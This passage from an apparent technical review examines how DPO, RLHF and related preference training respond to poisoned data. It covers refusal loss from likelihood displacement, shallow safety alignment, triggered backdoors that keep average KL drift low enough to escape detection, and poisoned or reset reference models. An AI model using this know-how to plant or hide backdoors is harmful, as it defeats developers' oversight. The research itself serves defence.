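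Real networks don't have a separate score for each response, so the displaced probability can go to unwanted responses. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They saw similar effects with IPO.

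Their explanation concerns the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words. A DPO step on this pair favours words whose vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards unrelated or opposite words.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the network's internal representations. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected response. Their score is H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖². They trained models on 512-pair groups with different score levels, and in every model, higher-scoring groups had more displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Differences in wording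 between the two responses did not predict displacement.

Pipano and colleagues tracked individual responses over four epochs of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a summarisation task and a weak anchor (β = 0.01). Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three. The model's win rate against the model it started from fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four. When they replaced the KL divergence with one that constrains a response more strongly as its probability falls, only 4.2% kept falling, and the win rate stayed near 51%.

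### Refusals lost without an attacker

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to increase how often two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refused unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model generated two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the better one.

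DPO on these pairs instead made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. Some of the probability that refusals lost went to compliant answers, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes".

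DPO training more than halved Llama's refusal rate, even though the reference model refused most of these requests and the data always ranked refusals above compliance. This is strong evidence against relying on DPO's anchor for safety. A search for flipped labels would have found nothing wrong with the data.

Refusal rates rose instead of falling when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Adding a term that trains the model to copy the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a range of models caused no displacement.

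The same findings suggest that displacement offers little protection against ordinary poisoning. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A poisoned pair that marks compliance as better than refusal is therefore probably among the pairs least prone to displacement, so DPO would make the compliant answer more likely. Razin and colleagues did not test poisoned pairs.

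### Which method stays closer to the reference?

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does, while Song and colleagues conclude the reverse. Both can be right because they make different assumptions.

| | Nika and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responses are related | Fixed shared features | In the counterexample, each can move separately | Shared network that changes during training |
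| Penalty on DPO's parameters for leaving the reference | Quadratic | None | Usually none |
| Limit on RLHF's rewards | Quadratic penalty on reward weights | Fixed cap, R′ | Often clipping or normalisation |
| Meaning of "closer" | More poisoned pairs needed to reach a target | Lower reverse KL | |

Log-linear features remove much of the freedom in the three-response example. If C's features are the average of A's and B's, keeping the odds of A against B unchanged also keeps C's probability unchanged. If C instead has a feature that A and B lack, comparing A with B doesn't constrain that feature's weight, but the quadratic penalty keeps it at its reference value.

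The penalty also limits how far DPO can drift, whatever the labels are. The balance equation behind Nika and colleagues' lower bound implies that, with n pairs in total, the parameters end at most √(0.278n/λ) from the reference. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so reverse KL is at most twice that distance, or 10.5 nats with 100 pairs and λ = 1. Applying the same λ to RLHF's reward weights limits their length to 5.3, but the policy moves 1/β times as far, so RLHF's limit is 105 nats at β = 0.1.

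The comparison reverses for larger datasets if RLHF's rewards are capped at R′ = 1, as Song and colleagues' assumption allows. RLHF's limit then stays at 20 nats however large the dataset is, while DPO's limit passes 20 nats at about 360 pairs and reaches 105 nats at 10,000. DPO's limit grows without bound as λ shrinks to zero. Actual drift may be much lower than these limits, but they show that DPO's advantage in Nika and colleagues' model comes from the quadratic penalty, and RLHF's advantage in Song and colleagues' model comes from the reward cap.

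Song and colleagues' account of drift fits ordinary training better, because developers often clip rewards but rarely add the quadratic penalty. However, their counterexample exaggerates how freely unseen responses can move. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, they trained on comparisons among only 50 responses. Both DPO and RLHF made the best unseen response more likely while preferred responses in the data became less likely, so a developer can want training to move probability outside the data.

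Shared features can also make DPO lower the probability of the best response. Gopalan and colleagues construct a log-linear model in which the reference gives three responses equal probability, so coverage is perfect. Increasing the model's single parameter, θ, raises the second-best response's score, lowers the best one's and leaves the worst one's unchanged. If most of the data compares the second-best response with the worst, DPO raises θ to fit those comparisons, and the best response becomes less likely. With true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and β = 10, the average reward falls slightly, from 2 to 1.97. Strong anchoring keeps the damage small but doesn't prevent it, even though every label follows the true preferences. An attacker could therefore, in principle, do harm just by changing which comparisons are common.

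*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also proves that DPO can do worse than RLHF when the model can't represent the ideal policy, and that collecting new comparisons from the model during training doesn't necessarily close the gap.

Neither result shows which method is harder to poison. An attacker might need many preference pairs to steer a DPO model to an exact target, even if the model drifts far in directions nobody chose.

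## Can a model stay close to its reference on average and still misbehave?

Even a training method that kept average drift from the reference low would not guarantee safe behaviour, because the model could still change completely on a few prompts.

Suppose the reference model complies with 1% of harmful requests of some kind, and poisoning raises that to 99%. The smallest reverse KL that permits this is

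0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

The divergence is this low only if the model moves probability from refusals to compliant answers and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. Any change of wording adds to it. For comparison, the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained on clean data drifted by 45 and 69 nats. A smaller increase in compliance, from 1% to 10%, takes only 0.14 nats. The divergence is larger for behaviour that starts out rarer, but it grows slowly. Raising the probability from one in a million to 99% takes 13.6 nats.

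Suppose such requests make up one in 10,000 prompts. The average KL then rises by about 0.00045 nats, too little for any developer to notice. A developer who measured drift on 1,000 random prompts would have a 90% chance of missing every affected one. With a secret trigger, that chance is practically 100%. The poisoned models in Fu and colleagues' benchmark did look nearly normal without their triggers.

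The KL penalty in RLHF restrains changes on rare prompts more than this average suggests. The objective weights both a prompt's reward and its KL penalty by how often the prompt appears, so rarity cancels out. At β = 0.1, moving to 99% compliance improves the objective only if the poisoned reward for complying exceeds the reward for refusing by about 0.46, however rare the request is. A cap on average KL does not restrain changes on rare prompts in this way. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a target KL, and a target of 1 nat would be more than 2,000 times the average KL added by the change in this example.

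### The first few tokens

A change can also be concentrated in a few tokens of a response. The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum, over token positions, of the expected divergence between their next-token predictions. If the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, and the two models make the same predictions after either a refusing or a complying opening, then all 4.5 nats come from those first few tokens. Averaged over a 200-token answer, that is about 0.02 nats per token.

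Real chat models come close to this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base version, which has had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. When they compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

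They suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model safe behavior beyond the opening of a response. People who write demonstrations don't normally begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this recovery either, because a model that opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

The reference model is itself unsafe once an answer has started badly. After five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued with harmful content 42% of the time, and after forty tokens, 57% of the time. A poisoned model that complies with a harmful request may therefore behave much like its reference after the opening tokens, so a strong anchor on those later tokens adds little protection.

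Shallow alignment also lets fine-tuning remove refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The fine-tuned model diverged most from the original on the first few tokens.

### Anchoring the opening more strongly

DPO has no way to treat the opening differently. Its margin adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens and multiplies the total by a single β, so a shift of 9 nats on one token counts the same as 0.045 nats on each of 200 tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a loss for supervised fine-tuning that gives each position t its own coefficient, β_t:

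L = − Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

Here y_<t is the response up to position t, and π_ref is the aligned model before fine-tuning. The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that each token has a weight of 2σ(−β_t × its log-ratio). The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it was under the reference. It falls to a tenth at a log-ratio of about 2.9/β_t, which is 1.5 nats for β_t = 2 and 29 nats for β_t = 0.1. With β_t = 2, training on a token has nearly stopped once the token is about 4.4 times as likely as it was under the reference.

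They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table compares this with using the same value at every position. All results are for Llama 2 7B chat. In the first attack, every training example was a harmful answer. In the second, half the examples were refusals and the other half were harmful answers to prompts with a trigger. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on clean examples of such problems.

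| Anchor | Harmful answers, first attack | Harmful answers with trigger, second attack | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.7% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on first five tokens only | 4.6% | 10.9% | 37.4% |

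A uniform anchor was either too weak to stop the attacks or, at β = 2, so strong that training on clean data made the model far worse at mathematics than it had been before training. Anchoring mainly the opening avoided most of this trade-off, but its advantage over a uniform anchor at β = 0.5 was modest, at least for the first attack.

The result also depended on a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. Every log-ratio is zero at the start, so every token has full weight and the anchor has no effect. Without the warm-up, the first attack succeeded 29.1% of the time instead of 4.6%. The anchor in DPO also has no effect at the first step.

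These attacks were on supervised fine-tuning, where the loss directly trains the model to reproduce the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did not test poisoned preferences, so their numbers may not apply to preference-based training.

They also tried to make the alignment deeper by training the model to return to a refusal after the first part of a harmful answer. This training helped much more against harmful openings than against harmful training data. Harmful continuations after forty tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples still brought the rate of harmful answers to 55%, and the triggered attack still reached 80%.

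### What has followed

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer one reason why training concentrates on the opening of a response. Once a refusal has begun, even the base model can predict the rest, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε). This limits what both supervised fine-tuning and DPO can change there, at least at the start of training. In their measurements, however, the probabilities of later tokens levelled off around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The theorem probably describes a real tendency, but it doesn't establish how strong it is. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead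 attributes the concentration to the fact that early tokens affect every later prediction and so collect gradient from many terms of the loss.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to anchor by identity instead of position. They select the tokens whose probability differs most between an aligned model and its base version on harmful prompts, many of them ordinary words such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Making 50 such tokens more likely in a base Qwen model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had no such effect. During fine-tuning, they penalise divergence from the aligned model only on these tokens. Like Qi and colleagues, they found that a uniform KL penalty either failed to preserve refusals or prevented the model from learning its task. When up to 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful,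 models trained with their method gave harmful answers 6% to 9% of the time on one benchmark, but 13.5% to 29.5% of the time on another.

The weakness of the reference model described above also affects their design. During training on a harmful answer, the reference model's input includes the harmful text so far, so it assigns lower probability to refusal words. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore blend in a second prediction, which the reference model makes without the user's prompt.

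Other work tries to extend the effect of safety training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the data in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, on average across three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful content can be detected from a model's internal state even deep into an answer, and that the signal is clearest at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

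Making a model more deeply safe can move it further from the starting model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, measured divergence from the base model separately on safety prompts and general prompts. Divergence was high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones, as its designers wanted. An overall average would have hidden this difference, and a tight KL cap on safety prompts could have blocked the improvement.

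### Attacks that leave most behaviour alone

Hillel and colleagues tested a feedback attack that uses prompts the model already answers falsely some of the time. The user then approves the false answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false answer to such prompts 47% of the time. Making that answer certain would take only 0.76 nats of KL divergence on those prompts, so a KL penalty would offer little resistance. The attack must also change the model's answers to ordinary questions, and under KTO it did. On two-option questions about invented animals, a Zephyr 7B model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and between 51% and 65% afterward, depending on the prompts used.

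The DPO result was much weaker. Hillel and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and report the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Scores on a general knowledge test did not change significantly. They describe the effect as comparable to KTO's, which seems inconsistent with KTO's 51–65%. It is also unclear whether 11% is the total rate or the increase over the original model. If it is the total, DPO added only about six points to the 5% baseline. The difference between DPO and KTO is weak evidence about anchoring, because both methods use a reference model and Hillel and colleagues neither state DPO's β nor test other values.

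Clean feedback did little to dilute the attack under KTO. In a test with fake financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the data contained no poison. Hillel and colleagues suggest that clean feedback on other subjects mostly doesn't counteract the false claim. That fits the two-response arithmetic, in which only opposing labels limit the effect of a poisoned one.

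One version of Jian and Yang's attack on image models leaves every label correct. In one kind of poisoned pair, the picture shows a green traffic light and the preferred answer is "green" rather than "red", but the attacker alters the picture so that training on the pair pushes the model towards calling red lights green. The attacker needs access to the starting model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. Because every margin starts at zero, neither β nor the reference affects which poisoned pairs the attacker ranks as most useful.

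Besides the traffic lights, Jian and Yang tested photographs of two politicians. With poison equal to 2% of the clean data, about 250 pairs, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in 80% of new photographs. Random changes to the training pictures had almost no effect. In a third test, with 5% poison, the same model called red cars blue 66.5% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so 86% of the time. The traffic-light attack changed the smaller model's scores on two general benchmarks by less than one point.

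The error appeared on normal pictures, with no trigger, and persisted through five epochs of training. Two common defences, random cropping and image compression, worked in only some cases. Filters for unusual images did no better than about chance.

Jian and Yang kept β at 0.1 and did not measure distance from the reference model, so the average drift is unknown. The attack itself could require little drift. They took each model's most likely answer at every step, so the wrong colour only had to become the most likely one. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% takes 1.6 nats of drift, and the attack needs that only on pictures of red lights.

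### Rare responses with extreme rewards

Low average KL can also go with a very high average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for RLHF when the rewards of the reference model's responses have a heavy upper tail. Formally, the condition is that for every s > 0,

e^(sx) × P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

If very high rewards get rarer more slowly than any exponential, then by the theorem, for any reward level M and any ε > 0, some model has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

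The proof constructs such a model by making extreme responses slightly less rare. If the average reward is about zero, the model can raise it by roughly one unit by assigning a total probability of 1/t to responses that score at least t. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the reference for a heavy tail, where the reference assigns those responses a probability of 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it assigns them e^(−t).

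| Reward of the rare responses (t) | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by a given amount falls towards zero as the high-reward responses become rarer and more extreme. This doesn't happen with a light tail, and Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL then also limits the average reward.

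If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the extra reward is worthless. The model in the last row behaves like its reference 99.9% of the time, so its true quality is about the same as before training, unless the remaining 0.1% of responses are very harmful. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

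They tested whether two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B, meet the heavy-tail condition. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of reward, which is very little for so large a divergence.

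This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't allow the low-divergence exploit, but both are small, and Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of possible text. They also doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. They did not test a poisoned reward model. Unanimous poisoned labels push rewards apart without limit, so an attacker might be able to create extreme scores that clean training would not.

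The theorem proves that such a model exists, but training may never find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about methods that cap KL or steer it towards a target, since a model that has reached its KL limit may gain more reward by exploiting errors in the reward than by improving its answers. The failure the theorem describes cannot occur if the reward is bounded, which is another reason for the clipping that Song and colleagues' bound relies on.

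DPO's implicit reward can't have this kind of tail either, so its problems with unseen responses have a different cause. The reward r is β times a response's log-ratio, and the trained model's probabilities add up to one, so the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses is exactly 1. The reference model therefore has at most an e^(−x/β) chance of producing a response with r above x.

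### What a limit on average distance still prevents

A KL limit still constrains an attacker who wants a model to behave badly everywhere, because changing its responses everywhere raises the average KL. Suppose the reference model shows some unwanted behaviour in 1% of its responses across all prompts. If the average reverse KL is 0.01 nats, poisoning can raise that rate to 2.7% at most. The maximum is 8% at 0.1 nats and 36% at 1 nat.

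This guarantee holds whatever the attacker does to the data, but it is useful only if there is a tight limit on how far the model can move from its reference. At 4.5 nats, the behaviour could already appear in 99% of responses, and ordinary DPO moves the model about ten times that far. A developer would have to keep the model much closer to its reference than usual, and preference training might then achieve very little.

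Broad attacks also need more poisoned data, as Pathmanathan and colleagues found for attacks without a trigger. Jian and Yang needed to poison only 2% of the data without a trigger, but their targets were narrow, such as the colour of a traffic light. Few clean preference pairs in a general dataset concern that topic, so, much as with a trigger, little of the data counteracted the poison.

Developers can partly compensate by measuring drift separately on the prompts they worry about most, such as requests for dangerous instructions. A rise of 4.5 nats would be obvious there if the attack has no trigger, but if it has one, the test prompts would need to include the secret phrase.

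## What if the reference model is itself poisoned, or is replaced during training?

The arguments so far assume the reference model is safe. But the anchor keeps the trained model close to whatever the reference model does, including any bad behaviour an attacker has already planted in it. This follows from the formula for the optimal model, which multiplies π_ref(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by Z(x).

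Suppose the reference model has a backdoor, and the preference data is clean but includes no triggered prompts. If the learned reward is the same for every response to a triggered prompt, the exponential reward term is a constant that Z(x) cancels, so π equals π_ref on that prompt for any β. In RLHF, the KL penalty would push the model back towards the backdoor if it began to move away. In DPO, there are no pairs on triggered prompts, so the model keeps the backdoor unless training on other prompts changes its behaviour on triggered ones.

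Training on honest pairs about ordinary harmful requests usually makes the model somewhat more likely to refuse triggered ones too. A strong anchor then works against the developer, because it limits this change. If the reference model complies with 95% of triggered requests, and clean training has the same effect on those prompts as labels that favour refusal 90% of the time, the odds formula from the two-response example gives compliance of 68% at β = 1, 19% at β = 0.5 and practically zero at β = 0.1.

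### How poison gets into the reference model

Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the same dataset they later use for DPO. For example, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) did this for their Pythia models in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. This fine-tuning improves coverage, since the reference model learns to produce responses like those in the pairs. But if a poisoned pair favours a harmful answer, supervised fine-tuning teaches the reference model to produce that answer.

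If the reference model is poisoned, DPO measures change from a model that already misbehaves some of the time. In the two-response example at β = 1, if the supervised stage has already raised the harmful answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, an attacker needs only 70% of the labels, instead of 90%, to make that answer as likely as the refusal.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used the same poisoned dataset for both stages and measured the result after each. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on the preferred replies, and trained a reward model on the preference pairs. The poisoned share can differ a lot between the stages. In the Reddit data, 1% of the preference pairs were poisoned, compared with 5.1% of the supervised examples, because they kept only the most upvoted original reply to each question. In the Anthropic data, 4.6% of the pairs and 2.3% of the supervised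 examples were poisoned.

After the supervised stage alone, the model mentioned the target in the intended tone in 0.3% to 31% of its replies, depending on the target, tone and dataset. Three rounds of best-of-N training followed. In each round, the model wrote 32 replies to each prompt and then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. On the Anthropic data, favourable mentions of Coca-Cola rose from 7.9% after the supervised stage to 55.5%, 97.4% and 99.9% over the three rounds. An attack counted as successful if the rate rose and ended at 10% or more. Every attack with a rate above 5.3% after the supervised stage succeeded, while results below that rate were mixed.

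In these runs the reward model had also learned from poisoned pairs, so they don't isolate the effect of poison in the supervised stage. To estimate that effect, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the poisoned model's replies. It chose few of the poisoned replies until they were in the majority. The researchers therefore suggest getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least using separate sources for the two stages. This might work less well on some datasets, because even a clean reward model can favor poisoned replies. The clean reward model for the Reddit data preferred the poisoned reply to the original in 65% of comparisons, against 22% for the Anthropic data.

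The experiment shows how later training can amplify poison in the starting model. It doesn't show how anchoring would affect that amplification, because best-of-N training has no reference model in its loss.

### Does clean preference training remove the poison?

Sanderson and colleagues tested DPO with a backdoored model as the reference. Their supervised data included 4,500 refusal examples. Poisoning 2% of these (90 examples) made the fine-tuned model comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests. In the DPO experiments, they poisoned 0.5% (about 22 examples) and then trained on clean harmlessness pairs from the Anthropic data. Attack success fell to nearly zero in every model.

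So anchoring to a poisoned reference doesn't always preserve the poison. The clean pairs here covered the same choice the backdoor controlled, whether to go along with a harmful request, and the trigger was an ordinary-sounding sentence. Both probably helped the training carry over to triggered prompts. Sanderson and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and model size but not β, so they didn't test whether a stronger anchor would have preserved the backdoor.

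A small amount of poisoned preference data was enough to restore the backdoor. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an attacker who poisoned only the DPO stage needed to poison 2% of the pairs to reach 100% success. When the reference model had already been trained on the 22 poisoned supervised examples, poisoning 1% of the pairs or less brought success close to 100%. The paper describes the two contributions as additive, which fits the odds formula, where the final log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the shift that the labels produce.

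In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that clean DPO had almost no effect on a backdoor planted during pretraining. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain Qwen3 models, so that the finished command-line agent would download and run an attacker's script when a certain kind of file path appeared. All later training was clean, including DPO on the Anthropic harmlessness data. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded was 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after it.

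Allowing 32 attempts can hide a large fall in the single-attempt success rate. But a second backdoor with a different trigger, which started at only 13.1%, was no weaker after DPO either, at 13.8%. The obvious difference from Sanderson and colleagues' experiment is that these preference pairs were unrelated to running commands. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) also planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. One of them still made models produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

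Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, poisoned the reasoning in supervised examples but left the questions and final answers unchanged. Models trained on these examples learned behaviors such as recommending a particular textbook or VPN service, even on topics the poisoned examples didn't cover. To test whether preference training would remove such a behavior, they ran DPO on a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. In the table, GPQA is a science test and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

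| Model | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 60.0% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one epoch of clean DPO | 56.0% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two epochs of clean DPO | 51.0% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The attack still worked on about half of the test questions. With only 100 questions, the nine-point fall could be partly due to chance. The mathematics score fell by more than twelve points even though the preference pairs were about mathematics, so DPO may have damaged the model generally instead of removing the poison. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in the new pairs conflicted with what the model had learned, and that removing the poisoned behaviour cleanly would take a specialised preference dataset. They did not vary the anchor, so we can't tell from this result whether the anchor helped to preserve the poison.

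### Replacing the reference model during training

Some methods deliberately update the reference model during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues' Trust-Region DPO does this in one of two ways. A soft update blends a fraction of the trained model's parameters into the reference model at every step. A hard update copies the trained model over the reference model at fixed intervals, every 512 steps in one of their better settings. Iterative DPO uses the latest model as the reference in each round and also collects new comparisons between that model's responses.

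Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to stop DPO from moving probability to responses outside the data. They suspect that once training starts to lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, the decline is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the margin grows. Copying the trained model into the reference resets every margin to zero. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO made responses outside the data more likely, and both kinds of reference update reduced this effect. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, updating the reference raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model by 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO.

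Proponents of replacing the reference model during training acknowledge that this loosens the tie to the original model, but argue that moving away from it is fine if the results improve. That is reasonable when the labels are clean, but when they are poisoned, loosening the tie weakens the protection it was supposed to provide.

How much protection is lost can be calculated for contested labels. In each round, DPO multiplies the harmful-to-safe odds by (q / (1 − q))^(1/β), where q is again the share of labels that favour the harmful response. If each round starts from the result of the last and q stays the same, the factors multiply:

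odds after k rounds = reference odds × ( q / (1 − q) )^(k/β)

This is the result of a single round at β/k. The table again uses a reference model that gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.1, now with repeated rounds at β = 0.5.

| Share of labels favouring the harmful response (q) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 1 round at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
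| 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A developer who trains for five rounds at β = 0.5, resetting the reference between rounds, has thus in effect trained at β = 0.1 and lost all the protection of the higher β, even if they report β = 0.5.

Resetting the reference also lets poisoned labels exceed IPO's finite limit. Each round allows unanimous labels to shift the log-odds by 1/(2τ) nats from the current reference, so k rounds allow a shift of k/(2τ). At τ = 1, five rounds of unanimous poison raise the harmful answer's probability to 0.57, and ten raise it to 0.94, compared with 0.15 under a fixed reference.

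The calculation assumes that every round runs until the loss stops falling. With very frequent resets, the margins never get far from zero and the weight on each pair stays near one half. β then only scales the updates, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves.

The assumption that q stays constant fits Trust-Region DPO better than iterative DPO, because Trust-Region DPO reuses one dataset. When developers collect new comparisons from a model that has begun to give harmful answers, honest annotators will see those answers and can mark them down. A trigger would also avoid this correction, because annotators would not see the harmful answers unless their prompts contained it.

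The same rule holds for RLHF with a fixed reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it for reference resets, in which the KL penalty switches to the current model every few hundred steps. Over k rounds, Song and colleagues' limit on drift therefore rises from 2R′/β to 2kR′/β. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.5, five rounds raise the limit from 4 nats to 20.

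In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, though, resets worked better than lowering β. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate, stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. After five resets, a run at β = 0.3 scored about the same on the training reward as a run without resets at β = 0.06, roughly as the rule predicts, but the run with resets scored clearly higher on the stronger reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against human-written summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference and a tuned β.

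Their explanation is that long rounds of training settle in flat regions, where small changes to the model barely alter the reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there. Trust-Region DPO showed no such benefit in the same tests, scoring between 1.4 points below and 1.8 points above ordinary DPO. They suggest the benefit is absent because DPO has no separate reward model.

Neither team trained on poisoned preferences, so the claim that resets cause a loss of protection is a prediction. Ackermann and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect resets to help against poison. The team warns that favouring flat regions could backfire if the reward model is wrong across a broad region. A reward model that has learned to favour every compliant answer to a triggered prompt might be wrong in this way.

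### Choosing a different reference model

The reference model can be different from the model that training starts from. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and tried stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across the values of β they tried.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
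|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training. Mistral 7B did best with the newer Mistral model, and Tülu 2, which derives from Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. Liu and colleagues think the two models need to be similar, but they have no way to predict which pairs will work.

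The best β also rose, from 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference to 1 with the stronger reference that suited it. A good outside reference might therefore let a developer anchor strongly against poisoned labels without giving up quality. Liu and colleagues measured only how well the models followed instructions, and did not test poisoned data.

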